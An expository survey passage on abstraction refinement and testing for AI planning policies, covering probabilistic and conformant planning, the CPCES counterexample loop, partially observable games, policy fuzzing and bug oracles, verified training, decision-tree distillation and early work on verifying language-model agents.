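Random outcomes do not always require sets of paths. *Cartesian Abstractions and Saturated Cost Partitioning in Probabilistic Planning* (Klößner, Seipp and Steinmetz, 2023) adapts Cartesian refinement to stochastic shortest-path problems, where the aim is to find a policy that is certain to reach the goal eventually, at the lowest expected cost.

When outcomes are random, the abstract solution is a policy instead of a plan. The program follows this policy from the single known initial state through every possible outcome, looking for the same three kinds of flaw as in classical planning. A policy that matches the abstract one in every reachable state also has the same expected cost, so the program can reject the policy at the first flaw without adding up path probabilities or splitting the initial states.

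Suppose a transition with k outcomes begins and always ends in the same abstract state. Splitting that state in two creates at most two combinations of starting and ending halves, not the 2ᵏ⁺¹ that would be possible if each outcome could end in either half independently. This is because each outcome either sets the split variable to a known value or leaves it unchanged, so the half where the transition begins determines the half where each outcome ends.

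A search guided by one of these abstractions solved 92 of 180 planning tasks, compared with 90 for a Cartesian abstraction that ignored the probabilities and 95 for a pattern database. The new abstraction often gave better estimates, but the program spent over 90% of its time finding abstract policies. With enough time and memory, refinement finds the optimal expected cost.

### When the policy chooses at random

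In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) consider policies that choose actions at random in an environment where each action has only one result. For example, a policy may brake with probability 0.6 in one state and 0.8 in another. If an abstract state contains both, its transition for braking needs the probability interval from 0.6 to 0.8.

Solving this model gives an upper bound on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, but not a reliable lower bound. Refinement also works without counterexamples. The program splits an abstract state if the probability of some action varies too much within it, and chooses the cut by sampling the network at 1,000 points.

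The bounds depended strongly on the shape of the abstract states. For a policy that has to keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps, one setting with rectangular states gave an upper bound of 0.63 on the probability of failure. With octagons, the bound was 0, which proves that the policy cannot fail in that time. The two runs took 30 and 33 minutes. The bound of 0.63 came entirely from the abstraction, but the program could not have detected this without checking a counterexample against the concrete model.

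## What breaks when the initial state is only partly known?

The Cartesian algorithm starts from one fully known initial state. Saribatur and Eiter point out that classical planning leaves out incomplete initial states, which are a known source of complexity. Their own search robot starts from an incomplete state because it does not know where the obstacles are.

An incomplete initial state is a description that leaves several concrete initial states possible. Suppose an agent is in a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. It starts in cell 1, 2 or 3, and its goal is cell 4. The action "right" moves it one cell to the right, or leaves it in place if it is already in cell 4. We can ask three questions about this agent:

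- Does a given policy that sees the full state reach the goal from every possible start?
- Is there a single plan that reaches the goal from every possible start?
- What can a policy achieve if it acts only on what the agent observes and remembers?

### One bad start is enough

A fixed policy fails if

*there is some initial state s₀ in S₀ from which a run under the policy fails.*

Suppose the policy moves right in cells 1 and 3 and left in cell 2. The agent reaches the goal if it starts in cell 3, but if it starts in cell 1, it moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. That one starting cell is enough to show that the policy fails.

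An over-approximation needs no change when the initial state is only partly known, because including more initial states can only add runs. If we are unsure whether the agent could start in cell 2, we can include it, at the risk of a false alarm. Clarke's path check already allows several initial states.

Even the Cartesian algorithm can look for such a failure. We make the unsafe states the goal, as before, and add a free first step in which an operator chooses the initial state. The search then looks for one initial state and one run from it that reaches an unsafe state.

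### One plan for every start

Finding a plan that works from every possible initial state is called conformant planning. The agent receives no observations along the way, so it cannot adapt. Cimatti and Roveri (2000), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, compare it to controlling a microprocessor that has just been switched on, whose state is unknown and cannot be observed. Here we need

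*one plan that works from s₀, for every initial state s₀ in S₀.*

Suppose we give the Cartesian algorithm all three start cells. Its search returns the lowest-cost path from any of them to the goal, which is "right" from cell 3. It then checks this plan from only one concrete state. If that state is cell 3, the plan works, and the algorithm returns it as optimal. But from cell 1 the same plan ends in cell 2.

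If the check tried every start, it would reject the plan, but refinement could not repair the model. Even when every cell is its own abstract state, the cheapest path still goes from cell 3 to cell 4, and there is nothing left to split. A real run does reproduce this path, so it is not spurious in the usual sense. The fault is in the search, which accepts a path if it works from just one start.

To find a conformant plan, the search has to keep track of the belief state, which is the set of concrete states the agent might be in. In the corridor, three moves to the right change it as follows:

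*{1, 2, 3} → {2, 3, 4} → {3, 4} → {4}*

The plan works because every state in the last set is a goal state. Each action must also be possible in every state in the current belief state. If "right" were impossible in cell 4, the agent could not safely try it a second time, and the corridor would have no conformant plan.

The difficulty is the number of belief states, which are non-empty sets of concrete states. A model with N concrete states has 2ᴺ − 1 belief states. With 20 yes-or-no variables, N is about a million, and the number of belief states has 315,653 digits.

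The estimates from a Cartesian abstraction still give a lower bound on the length of a conformant plan. Such a plan has to work from every possible initial state, so it is at least as long as the highest estimate for any of them. In the corridor this bound is 3, which is the right answer. But it can be much too low. On an empty 5 × 5 grid where the agent must reach the centre, no cell is more than 4 moves away, but the shortest conformant plan takes 12. The agent has to move towards one wall four times to be sure of reaching it, come back two cells, and then do the same along the other axis.

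### How much harder conformant planning is

Grastien and Scala (2018), in *Sampling Strategies for Conformant Planning*, and Zhang, Grastien and Scala (2020), in *Computing Superior Counter-Examples for Conformant Planning*, cite the following results:

| Question | One known initial state | Incomplete initial state |
|---|---|---|
| Does a given plan work? | easy: execute it | co-NP-complete |
| Does any plan exist? | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |

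EXPSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory exponential in the size of the input. It is strictly larger than PSPACE, so no translation can turn every conformant task into a classical task of similar size. The results assume the usual compact descriptions, in which the list of variables is much shorter than the list of states.

Plans can also be much longer. With n yes-or-no variables, a shortest classical plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps, because it never visits a state twice. A shortest conformant plan only has to avoid repeating belief states, so it can have up to 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, as *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* (2025) notes. For n = 5, this raises the limit from 31 steps to about 4.3 billion.

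Limiting the plan's length makes conformant planning easier. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if plans have at most polynomially many steps and every action is always possible, according to *Towards Automated Integration of Guess and Check Programs in Answer Set Programming*. A program can guess a plan and then check whether it fails from some initial state.

### Why linked unknowns need so many Cartesian sets

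Incomplete information often links variables. For example, Saribatur and Eiter assume that the obstacles never wall off the missing person, so whether one cell can be blocked depends on many others. Cartesian sets describe such links poorly because they list each variable's allowed values separately.

Take n pairs of variables xᵢ and yᵢ, each 0 or 1, and suppose all we know is that xᵢ = yᵢ in every pair. This leaves 2ⁿ possible states. Suppose we want to cover exactly these states, and no others, with Cartesian sets. Each set can then contain only one state:

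1. Suppose a Cartesian set in the cover contains two different states, s and t.
2. They differ in some pair i. Since xᵢ = yᵢ in both, this pair is 0, 0 in one of them and 1, 1 in the other.
3. The set therefore allows both values of xᵢ and both values of yᵢ.
4. Because the set is Cartesian, it also contains the state that agrees with s except that xᵢ has its value from t. In that state xᵢ ≠ yᵢ, so the cover includes a state it should leave out.

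An exact cover therefore needs 2ⁿ Cartesian sets, which is 1,024 for n = 10. With predicates, we need only the n conditions xᵢ = yᵢ, because the abstract state in which all of them are true contains exactly the possible states.

A program does not always need an exact cover. It could put all the initial states into one large Cartesian set, which for n = 10 contains 1,048,576 states. This works if the impossible states in the set cause no false alarms, but some policies require an exact cover. Suppose a robot passes n doors, each with a lamp that is lit exactly when the door is locked. The robot pushes every door whose lamp is off, and pushing a locked door is unsafe. Let xᵢ = 1 mean that door i is locked and yᵢ = 1 that its lamp is lit.

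The policy is safe, but by the argument above, any Cartesian abstract state that contains two different initial states also contains a state in which some door is locked and its lamp is off. The robot would push that door, so the abstract model contains a failure run. A Cartesian abstraction can prove the policy safe only if it gives every initial state its own abstract state, which takes more than a billion abstract states for 30 doors. With the predicates xᵢ = yᵢ, one abstract state for each position of the robot is enough, because the robot never changes a lock or a lamp.

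The program still has to find these predicates. Clarke's program would use xᵢ = yᵢ if the condition appeared in the description of the system. Witness splitting, the repair for neural policies, would not produce this predicate because it only compares single variables with numbers.

### Using a failed start to improve the plan

Grastien and Scala (2017), in *Intelligent Belief State Sampling for Conformant Planning*, found a way to use counterexamples without building belief states. Their planner, CPCES, keeps a small sample of initial states and works as follows:

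1. Start with an empty sample.
2. Find a plan that works from every state in the sample. If there is none, report that the task has no solution.
3. Look for an initial state from which the plan fails. If there is none, return the plan.
4. Otherwise, add that initial state to the sample and return to step 2.

The counterexample is now an initial state, and refinement adds it to the sample instead of splitting an abstract state. The simplified problem leaves out most of the initial states. Any plan that works from all the initial states also works from the sampled ones, so if the sample has no plan, the full task has none either. However, a plan that works for the sample may not solve the full task.

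For the corridor, CPCES might go through these rounds:

| Round | Sample | Plan | Start where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no actions | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | right | 1 |
| 3 | 3 and 1 | right, right, right | none |

The final plan also works from cell 2, which was never in the sample. If the first counterexample had been cell 1, the program would have needed only two rounds.

To find a plan for the sample, CPCES builds a classical planning task with one copy of every variable for each sampled state. An action affects all the copies at once and is possible only if it is possible in every copy. In round 3 the agent's position has two copies, and their pair of values changes from (3, 1) to (4, 2), (4, 3) and finally (4, 4). The number of actions stays the same, but the number of facts grows with the sample, so the method becomes impractical beyond a few hundred sampled states.

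To find an initial state from which the plan fails, CPCES builds a logical formula with the plan fixed and the initial state unknown. The formula requires that the initial state is possible, that each later state follows from the previous one, and that either some action is impossible or the last state is not a goal state. A solver then looks for a solution. Because the program never lists the possible initial states, n pairs with xᵢ = yᵢ add only n short conditions.

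This check is a search for a policy failure, because a plan is a policy that ignores everything the agent sees, and the solver searches for an initial state from which the plan fails. With a neural policy, the formula would grow as quickly as it does in bounded model checking.

CPCES always ends with a correct answer if it has enough time and memory, because each round adds a new initial state and there are finitely many. If the classical planner finds optimal plans, so does CPCES.

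### How many starts the sample needs

Grastien and Scala compared CPCES with T1, a fast conformant planner, on 79 tasks. CPCES solved 66 and T1 solved 62, but their results differed with the task's width, which is the largest number of initially unknown variables that can jointly affect one condition in the goal or in an action's precondition. In domains with a width above 1, CPCES solved 31 of the 35 tasks and T1 solved 22. In the other domains, CPCES solved 35 of 44 and T1 solved 40, and T1 was usually much faster.

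The samples were often small. In one task, a robot had to collect two objects from a grid of 64 cells without knowing where they were, which gave 64 × 64 = 4,096 possible initial states. CPCES needed 129 of them in its sample. The run took about 25 minutes. The classical planner used about 90% of that time, and the solver that looked for initial states where the plan failed used 3%.

The sample is small because the agent's column never affects its row on the empty 5 × 5 grid, so a plan has to deal with only five possible columns and five possible rows. Grastien and Scala call such a combination of relevant initial values a tag. They prove that CPCES needs at most T + 1 rounds, where T is the number of tags. Here T is 10, so the limit is 11 rounds, although there are 25 initial states. Two opposite corners are a large enough sample, because any plan that works from both also works from every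 other cell.

If the grid has a swamp that the agent cannot leave, the agent's row and column together determine whether it gets stuck. Each tag must then include both, so there can be about as many tags as initial states. In general, the number of tags can grow exponentially with the width.

Grastien and Scala tested a version that drops a counterexample (an initial state) if the others still defeat every plan tried so far. This makes the sample smaller, but the program can discard a useful state and have to find it again later. On one task, the original version, which keeps every counterexample, needed 16 rounds and about half a second, while the new version needed 4,114 rounds and nearly 16 minutes.

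The smaller sample helped more on tasks without a solution. On a 20 × 20 grid with a swamp away from the walls, the original version took 733 seconds and collected 138 initial states to prove that no plan exists. The version that dropped states took 14 seconds and needed 10. A person can also see much more easily why no single plan handles every initial state when there are 10 to read instead of 138.

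The choice of counterexample also affects the number of rounds. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, three items may each be in any of four places. The program needs ten rounds if every new counterexample moves only one item to a new place, but only four if each one moves all three. Their planner therefore improves each counterexample until no other initial state has all of its new tags and at least one more.

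On the bomb-disposal tasks that both versions solved, this reduced the average number of rounds from 61 to 3 and the planning time from 96 seconds to 4. On tasks where all the unknowns affect each other, the extra search only made the program slower.

### Repairing the plan instead of replacing it

CPCES discards a failed plan and computes a new one. The planner in *Improvements to the Generate-and-Complete Approach to Conformant Planning* keeps the plan and inserts actions so that it works from the new start. In the corridor, it would turn "right" into "right, right, right". The repair may make the plan fail from an earlier start, so the planner checks again after each change. It also deletes stretches of the plan that leave the sampled belief state unchanged.

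With an hour and 16 GB of memory per task, this planner solved 989 of 1,179 tasks. The next best planner solved 784, and two versions of CPCES solved 473 and 481. One task had about 10¹⁶ initial states, and the new planner solved it in 24 seconds using 84 of them.

The repairs do not always work well. On one object-pushing task, the new planner needed 2,871 rounds, while CPCES needed 13. In several domains the new planner solved nothing, in some cases because it could neither repair the plans it found nor generate all the alternatives. It solved 56 of the 101 tasks with especially uncertain initial states, while an older planner that stores belief states as logical formulas solved 84.

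Other papers extend the original loop or speed it up. *Improvements to CPCES* (Zhang and Grastien, 2023) starts with several carefully chosen counterexamples, which reduces calls to the classical planner. *Non-Deterministic Conformant Planning Using a Counterexample-Guided Incremental Compilation to Classical Planning* (Scala and Grastien) allows actions with uncertain outcomes. *A Counter-Example Based Approach to Probabilistic Conformant Planning* (Zhang, Grastien and Gretton) looks for a plan whose probability of success exceeds a given threshold.

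Cartesian abstraction could also be useful inside the loop, since each sample gives an ordinary classical task. But these tasks contain conditional effects, which depend on the state in which the agent acts. Suppose an action sets z to 1 if x is 1 and otherwise leaves z unchanged. It leads to z = 1 from states where x = 1 or z = 1, which do not form a Cartesian set. This violates property P4, which Seipp and Helmert's splits rely on. Pozo and Seipp (2025), in *Abstraction Heuristics for Classical Planning Tasks with Conditional Effects*, show how to compute Cartesian abstractions for such tasks. The resulting estimates are competitive with the best existing ones and often better.

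### When the agent can see part of the state

A conformant plan ignores observations, but most agents have sensors. Suppose a robot must leave a room by the left or right door, one of which leads to a trap. The robot cannot see which door is safe, but it has a sensor whose reading keeps the same sign if the left door is safe and changes sign at every step if the right one is.

After two readings, the robot can work out where to go. The second reading alone is not enough, because a positive reading is possible in both cases. The right action depends on the belief state, which in turn depends on everything the robot has observed so far:

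| First reading | Second reading | Belief about the safe door |
|---|---|---|
| positive | none yet | left or right |
| positive | positive | left |
| positive | negative | right |

The example is adapted from *Abstraction Refinement for Games with Incomplete Information* (Dimitrova and Finkbeiner, 2008), which first extended CEGAR to such problems. The paper treats the problem as a game in which the agent tries to avoid unsafe states and the environment controls everything else.

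Abstraction can cause two new kinds of mistake. If the abstract model separates "left is safe" from "right is safe" and lets the robot act on the difference, the abstract robot can walk straight to the safe door without using its sensor. This policy works in the model, but the real robot cannot carry it out. If the abstract model leaves out the sign of the sensor reading, the abstract robot can never tell the two cases apart, so it loses a game that the real robot can win.

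Dimitrova and Finkbeiner prevent the first mistake by building the abstract game in two steps:

1. Merge concrete states that agree on every predicate, and put the agent at a disadvantage by limiting its moves, as in Chatterjee and colleagues' games.
2. Group the abstract states that the agent cannot tell apart, given the predicates it has been able to observe. The agent must choose one move for the whole group, and the group is unsafe if any state in it is unsafe.

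The result is a finite game in which the agent knows which group it is in. If the agent can win this game, it can also win the real one using only what it can see. The order matters because the second step can increase the number of states exponentially. Grouping 1,000 concrete states directly could give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 groups, while 10 abstract states give at most 1,023.

If the environment wins the abstract game, its winning strategy is the counterexample. This strategy is a tree of moves, since it must include a response to everything the agent might do. The counterexample can be spurious because it uses moves that are impossible in the real game, because the real agent has moves that the abstract agent lacks, or because the abstract agent knows too little. In the last case, the program has to add a predicate about something the agent can see. For the robot, this predicate is "the reading is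 positive", even though neither sign is dangerous in itself.

The new predicates must not mix visible and hidden variables. In the example with the doors and lamps, the predicate xᵢ = yᵢ was ideal for checking a fixed policy, because the policy already determined how the robot reacted to each lamp. But it is not enough for finding a policy when the robot can see the lamps but not the locks. Without the additional predicate "lamp i is lit", the abstract robot could not distinguish lit lamps from unlit ones and would have to treat all the doors alike. Dimitrova and Finkbeiner therefore developed a form of interpolation that keeps visible and hidden variables apart. They prove that the loop ends for some important kinds of infinite game, including certain games with clocks.

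### Checking a policy with memory

If the policy is already fixed, we can treat the agent's memory as part of the state and check the policy as if the state were fully observable, without using a game or belief states. The robot with the sensor has four possible initial states, since either door may be safe and the first reading may be positive or negative.

Suppose the policy goes left if the second reading is positive and right if it is negative. It fails when the left door is safe and both readings are negative, and an ordinary check finds this failure. The same kind of check shows that a policy succeeds from all four starts if it remembers the sign of the first reading and goes left only when the second has the same sign.

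We can even merge states with different observations, as long as the abstract model includes every action the policy might choose in any of them.

The difference between checking a policy and finding one is even greater when outcomes are random. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) studies partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), in which actions have random outcomes and the agent sees only an observation of each state. Here a belief assigns a probability to each state, so there can be infinitely many beliefs.

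A policy can be represented as a finite-state controller with a fixed number of memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the next action and the next node. In one example, a robot on a 4 × 3 grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. A controller with four nodes moves the robot right three times and then up and down between two safe cells. The probability that all three moves to the right succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729, and from there the robot stays safe forever.

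To check this controller, a program can combine the 12 cells with the 4 nodes, which gives at most 48 states, and calculate the probability of staying safe. In general, the check takes time polynomial in the sizes of the POMDP and the controller. But no algorithm can always decide whether some policy stays safe with a probability above a given threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that if such a policy exists, some finite-state controller also exceeds the threshold. A program could therefore try larger and larger controllers, but if none works, the search would never end.

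The paper's own method uses counterexamples to improve the controller. A sampling-based planner suggests actions for particular histories of observations, and a learning algorithm builds a controller from these suggestions. A model checker then tests the controller. If it is not safe enough, the model checker returns a set of runs that violate the requirement, and the program looks for a point where the controller's action differs from the planner's. It uses this point to correct the controller, then tests it again.

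The model checker guarantees that any controller it accepts is safe enough. The loop will find such a controller if the planner's own policy meets the requirement and needs only finite memory. In experiments, the prototype solved problems that are difficult for existing formal tools.

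## When is refinement a better way to find failures than running the policy?

Policy testing runs the policy from many states, usually in a simulator, without building an abstract model. Any failure it finds occurs in the simulator, so there are no spurious counterexamples to rule out. Policy size affects testing only because larger policies take longer to make each decision. *MDPFuzz* (2021) describes a tester that records only the states the policy passes through and the total reward, without needing the policy's internals or the transition function.

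However, running the policy without seeing a failure does not rule out rare failures. If a policy fails with probability p from a random start, n independent runs will all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After 10,000 runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that p is below about 0.0003.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose more revealing test states. They also need a way to decide whether a bad outcome is the policy's fault.

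### Deciding whether the policy is to blame

A policy may fail from a state where no policy could have succeeded. In 2022, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, proposed counting a state s as a bug only if another policy does better from it:

*V^π(s) ≠ V\*(s),*

where V^π(s) measures how well the tested policy π does from s, and V\*(s) is the best any policy can do. If all that matters is reaching the goal, s is a bug when a plan exists but the policy does not reach the goal. If cost matters too, s is also a bug when a cheaper plan exists.

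Deciding exactly whether a failure was avoidable is as hard as planning, and people mostly train policies for tasks where planning is too slow. Testers therefore use quicker checks called test oracles, which confirm some bugs but may miss others. One of Steinmetz and colleagues' oracles tries every sequence of up to two actions and runs the policy after each. If any of these runs reaches the goal, the original failure was avoidable. Another oracle applies when the agent can undo the effects of every action. A plan then exists from every test state, so every failure to reach the goal is a bug.

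Admissible heuristics, such as those from Cartesian abstractions, are of limited use here. Suppose the policy's plan costs 10 and the heuristic gives an estimate of 6. The best plan might still cost 10, so the estimate does not show that the policy did badly. An estimate of infinity proves that no plan exists, so the policy's failure to find one is not a bug. But Steinmetz and colleagues prove that confirming a bug with such bounds always requires finding a better solution than the policy's. Comparing the bounds for two different states does not help either.

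Some oracles compare runs instead of searching. Suppose a policy delivers a package when it starts with 10 units of fuel but fails from the same place with 12. The successful plan would also work with the extra fuel, so the failure is a bug. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes an early tester of this type by Eniser and colleagues. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues found in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) that such oracles can find bugs much faster than search-based ones, and that combining the two types worked best in almost every case.

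When only a simulator is available, a planner can still use it to try other actions. The tester in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) runs action sequences in the simulator to search for one that solves the task. If the planner succeeds where the agent failed, the task was solvable.

### Choosing the test states

Fuzzing is a way of generating test cases by repeatedly changing earlier ones. Steinmetz and colleagues' fuzzer starts with a pool that contains only the task's initial state and works as follows:

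1. Pick a random state from the pool.
2. Take a random walk of up to five actions from it, skipping actions that lead to states from which the goal is easily shown to be unreachable.
3. Add the final state to the pool if it contains a pair of variable values that no earlier state in the pool has.
4. Stop at 200 states or after five hours.

The walk can also favour actions that lead to states from which the policy needs many steps. If the walk reaches a state from which the policy fails, the fuzzer immediately considers adding that state to the pool.

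The researchers tested neural policies called ASNets, using only tasks that the policy solved from the normal initial state. The last two columns give the average share of test states from which a plan existed but the policy did not reach the goal:

| Domain | Tasks the policy solved | Bugs without the bias | Bugs with the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 8.5% | 64.4% |
| Satellite | 16 of 20 | 16.9% | 85.7% |
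| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 4.0% | 28.5% |
| Transport | 24 of 60 | 17.7% | 50.9% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% |

The Scanalyzer policy solved every benchmark task, yet it failed avoidably from more than a quarter of the test states. The oracle matters because it separates avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. In Spanner, the pools contained 143 states on average, and the policy reached the goal from only 3 of them. No plan existed from any of the others, so none of these failures was a bug.

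These networks took at least 0.2 seconds per decision, and finding a meaningful number of bugs took hours. Test programs can also contain errors. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025) reports severe bugs in the original MDPFuzz code and significant differences between the code and the published algorithm.

### Finding the decision that caused a crash

Steinmetz and colleagues tested policies on planning tasks in which every action has one outcome. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to unsafe states and uncertain outcomes, using many of the same benchmarks as the work on refinement.

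Their fuzzer picks a random initial state and follows the policy. When an action has several possible outcomes, it chooses one that seems close to an unsafe state, estimating the distance from the numbers in the unsafe condition. For example, if "x ≤ 2" is unsafe, a state with x = 5 is at distance 3. If the estimates are tied, the fuzzer can look several steps ahead.

If a car accelerates into a wall, every earlier state from which it could have avoided the crash counts as a bug. Jain and colleagues therefore also look for the fault, the decision that takes the agent from a state where some policy could guarantee safety to one where none can. Their program goes backwards along the unsafe run and checks each state.

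The check, called TarjanSafe, is a depth-first search for a safe alternative policy. It tries different actions until every outcome either leads to a state it has shown to be safe or returns to a state already on the current path. In the second case, the agent may be able to stay in a safe loop forever. TarjanSafe decided most states in a fraction of a second and found at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs. Almost all of these runs had exactly one fault.

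The fuzzer found many more unsafe runs with the distance estimates than without them. In Blocksworld, however, it found none in 1,000 attempts per task with any setting. The policies there may have been safe, or their failures may have been too rare for the fuzzer to find.

TarjanSafe can also be very slow. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) gives an example with d layers of two states each, in which every action may lead to either state in the next layer. The last layer leads back to the start. TarjanSafe cannot record any state as safe until it has finished the whole loop, so it follows all 2^d paths. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion paths. The paper's new algorithm, iPI, starts with one policy and changes it only where it discovers unsafe states. Its running time is polynomial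 in the number of states, and it was about as fast as TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks.

### When a proof is worth the cost

Testing for failures only requires running the policy. Refinement needs an exact model and many slow solver calls, but it can prove that no failure exists in the model.

If the aim is only to find a failure, testing is usually the better first step. Putrich and colleagues, for example, used sampling to find failures in most of the neural policies on which their refinement loop had timed out. This comparison leaves out the policies that the loop could decide.

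In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues use both approaches on the same policies, as stages of one process. Their program fuzzes the policy, finds the faults, repairs them and fuzzes again. It runs a formal check only when fuzzing finds no new faults. They tried two methods for this check, one of which is the predicate abstraction for tree ensembles. The check often timed out, but it proved some repaired policies safe and, in one benchmark, found unsafe runs that fuzzing had missed.

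The repair works because each state uses only one leaf in each tree. The program makes the smallest change to the leaf values that forces a different action in every faulty state. Other states share some of these leaves, so one repair can also fix similar faults. In nearly all the benchmarks, the repaired policy was unsafe from fewer initial states and reached the goal at least as often as the original.

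Counterexamples can also guide further training. König and colleagues trace each failure their verifier finds back to an earlier region of states, then start about half of the new training episodes in such regions. In 53 of 60 runs on the mountain car, this turned an unsafe policy into one proved safe. For CartPole, it raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Two rounds with counterexamples achieved as much as ten rounds without them.

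König and colleagues could not prove that any of the CartPole policies with nearly perfect scores was safe for the full 200 steps. For one policy, the proof covered only 27 steps. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) test policies during training instead of formally verifying them.

### Training the policy on abstract states

Another option is to train a policy that is easy to check. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) does this by giving the network abstract states as inputs. Each abstract state is a box with a range of values for each variable. The network receives only the ends of these ranges, so it chooses the same action everywhere in the box.

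Because the policy takes a single action throughout each box, the program only has to evaluate the network once per box, which removes the hardest part of checking a neural policy. The program then computes where that action can lead. Suppose a car's position is between 0 and 0.2 and its velocity is between 0 and 0.02. After one step, its position is between 0 and 0.22. The program computes the new velocity range in the same way and adds a transition to every box that overlaps the result. It then checks the requirement on this abstract model. If the check fails, the program splits the boxes where the requirement is violated and trains the network again.

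Trainify does not check whether a counterexample is genuine, so a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary split and another round of training. Jin and colleagues explain that checking would be difficult because the abstraction hides which initial state the run came from. The usual proof that refinement must end also does not apply, because the state space is continuous and the policy changes in every round.

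Jin and colleagues tested 16 combinations of network and requirement on six control problems. Trainify eventually verified all 16. For conventionally trained networks, another tool, Verisig 2.0, verified 8. In six of the other eight cases, Verisig did not support the requirement, so the comparison overstates Trainify's advantage. Still, simulations found real violations by three of the conventionally trained networks and none by Trainify's.

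The rewards were similar for both kinds of training. Trainify's checking time depended much less on network size than Verisig's did. On one problem, doubling the neurons per layer from 100 to 200 increased Trainify's time from 1,132 to 1,242 seconds and Verisig's from 1,271 to 6,829 seconds.

The proof applies to the network together with the mapping from states to boxes, so the final controller must include both. The proof also depends on finding the true minimum and maximum of each variable after a step. Trainify uses a numerical optimizer for this, and if the optimizer misses an extreme value, the abstract model may lack a real transition. The method suits problems with few variables, since the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

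### Checking a decision tree instead of the network

Distillation trains a simpler model to imitate a network. A proof about the simpler model applies to the policy in use if that model replaces the network, as with the tree ensembles described earlier, but not if the network stays in use.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, take the second approach. In their main experiment, five drones controlled by neural networks exchange messages while they look for three targets on a 20 × 20 grid. Decision trees trained on 100,000 of the networks' decisions chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new cases. Farooq and Iqbal then checked the trees with the model checker PRISM, and the trees met 16 of 18 requirements. The calculated probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The calculated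 probability of capturing all the targets was 43.8%, below the required 50%.

Farooq and Iqbal also give a bound on how much worse the original networks could be:

*network's failure probability ≤ tree's failure probability + H × ε.*

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the share of decisions on which the tree and the network disagree. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the bound is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. To guarantee a collision probability of at most 1%, ε would have to be at most 0.000035, or about one disagreement in 28,600 decisions.

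The evidence about the networks themselves therefore comes from testing. In simulations with 10,000 episodes, they collided 0.2% of the time. Their results differed from the trees' by at most 0.6 percentage points on the safety requirements compared, but by up to 4.4 points on other requirements.

Even the result for the trees is not a strict proof. To limit the size of the PRISM model, Farooq and Iqbal include only two drones at a time and represent the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. They acknowledge that the model may omit some of what the drones can do, so it is not guaranteed to be an over-approximation.

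### How far this reaches language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model usually chooses each action based on the whole history of its observations and actions. Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, replace this history with a short summary. A Python program φ updates the summary at every step:

*sₜ = φ(sₜ₋₁, oₜ, aₜ₋₁),*

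where oₜ is the new observation and aₜ₋₁ is the previous action. For a household task, the summary might contain the agent's location, the places it has searched and what it is holding.

A language model proposes versions of φ, and the researchers test each one by running the agent. A version is acceptable if it uses less text than a simple starting program and the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as with the full history. Otherwise, another model compares the version's runs with full-history runs to see what information is missing, and the first model revises the program, up to three times.

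This resembles refinement because it restores omitted information after a failure, but it does not guarantee an over-approximation. Chittepu and colleagues require only that the agent's average success stays high, and they deliberately allow its behaviour to change. The agent with the summary may fail on tasks that the original agent solves, or avoid failures that the original agent would make, so finding no failure with the summary does not show that the original agent is safe.

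The method achieves its own aim of shortening the input, cutting the text by up to 71% on household tasks and 57% on science tasks. Over three evaluation runs, average success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history (95% confidence interval −1.8 to +5.3). On two of the ten types of task, the learned programs did little more than keep the recent history.

A readable memory program could still help with formal checking, because a checker can treat a policy's memory as part of the state. The checker would also need to know how the environment can respond and which actions the language model can choose, but Chittepu and colleagues treat both the environment and the model as black boxes.

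For smaller networks, one way around the second problem is to compute the policy's action in each state and build a model from those actions. Farooq and Iqbal mention COOL-MC, a tool that does this for single agents. This avoids reasoning about the network's weights, but without abstraction, the number of states limits what the tool can check.

Researchers have begun to apply formal verification to language models that make sequences of decisions. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) cites one example, *Verifying memoryless sequential decision-making of large language models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025). The restriction to memoryless decision-making is a major one, because it excludes agents that base their decisions on the history of the interaction.
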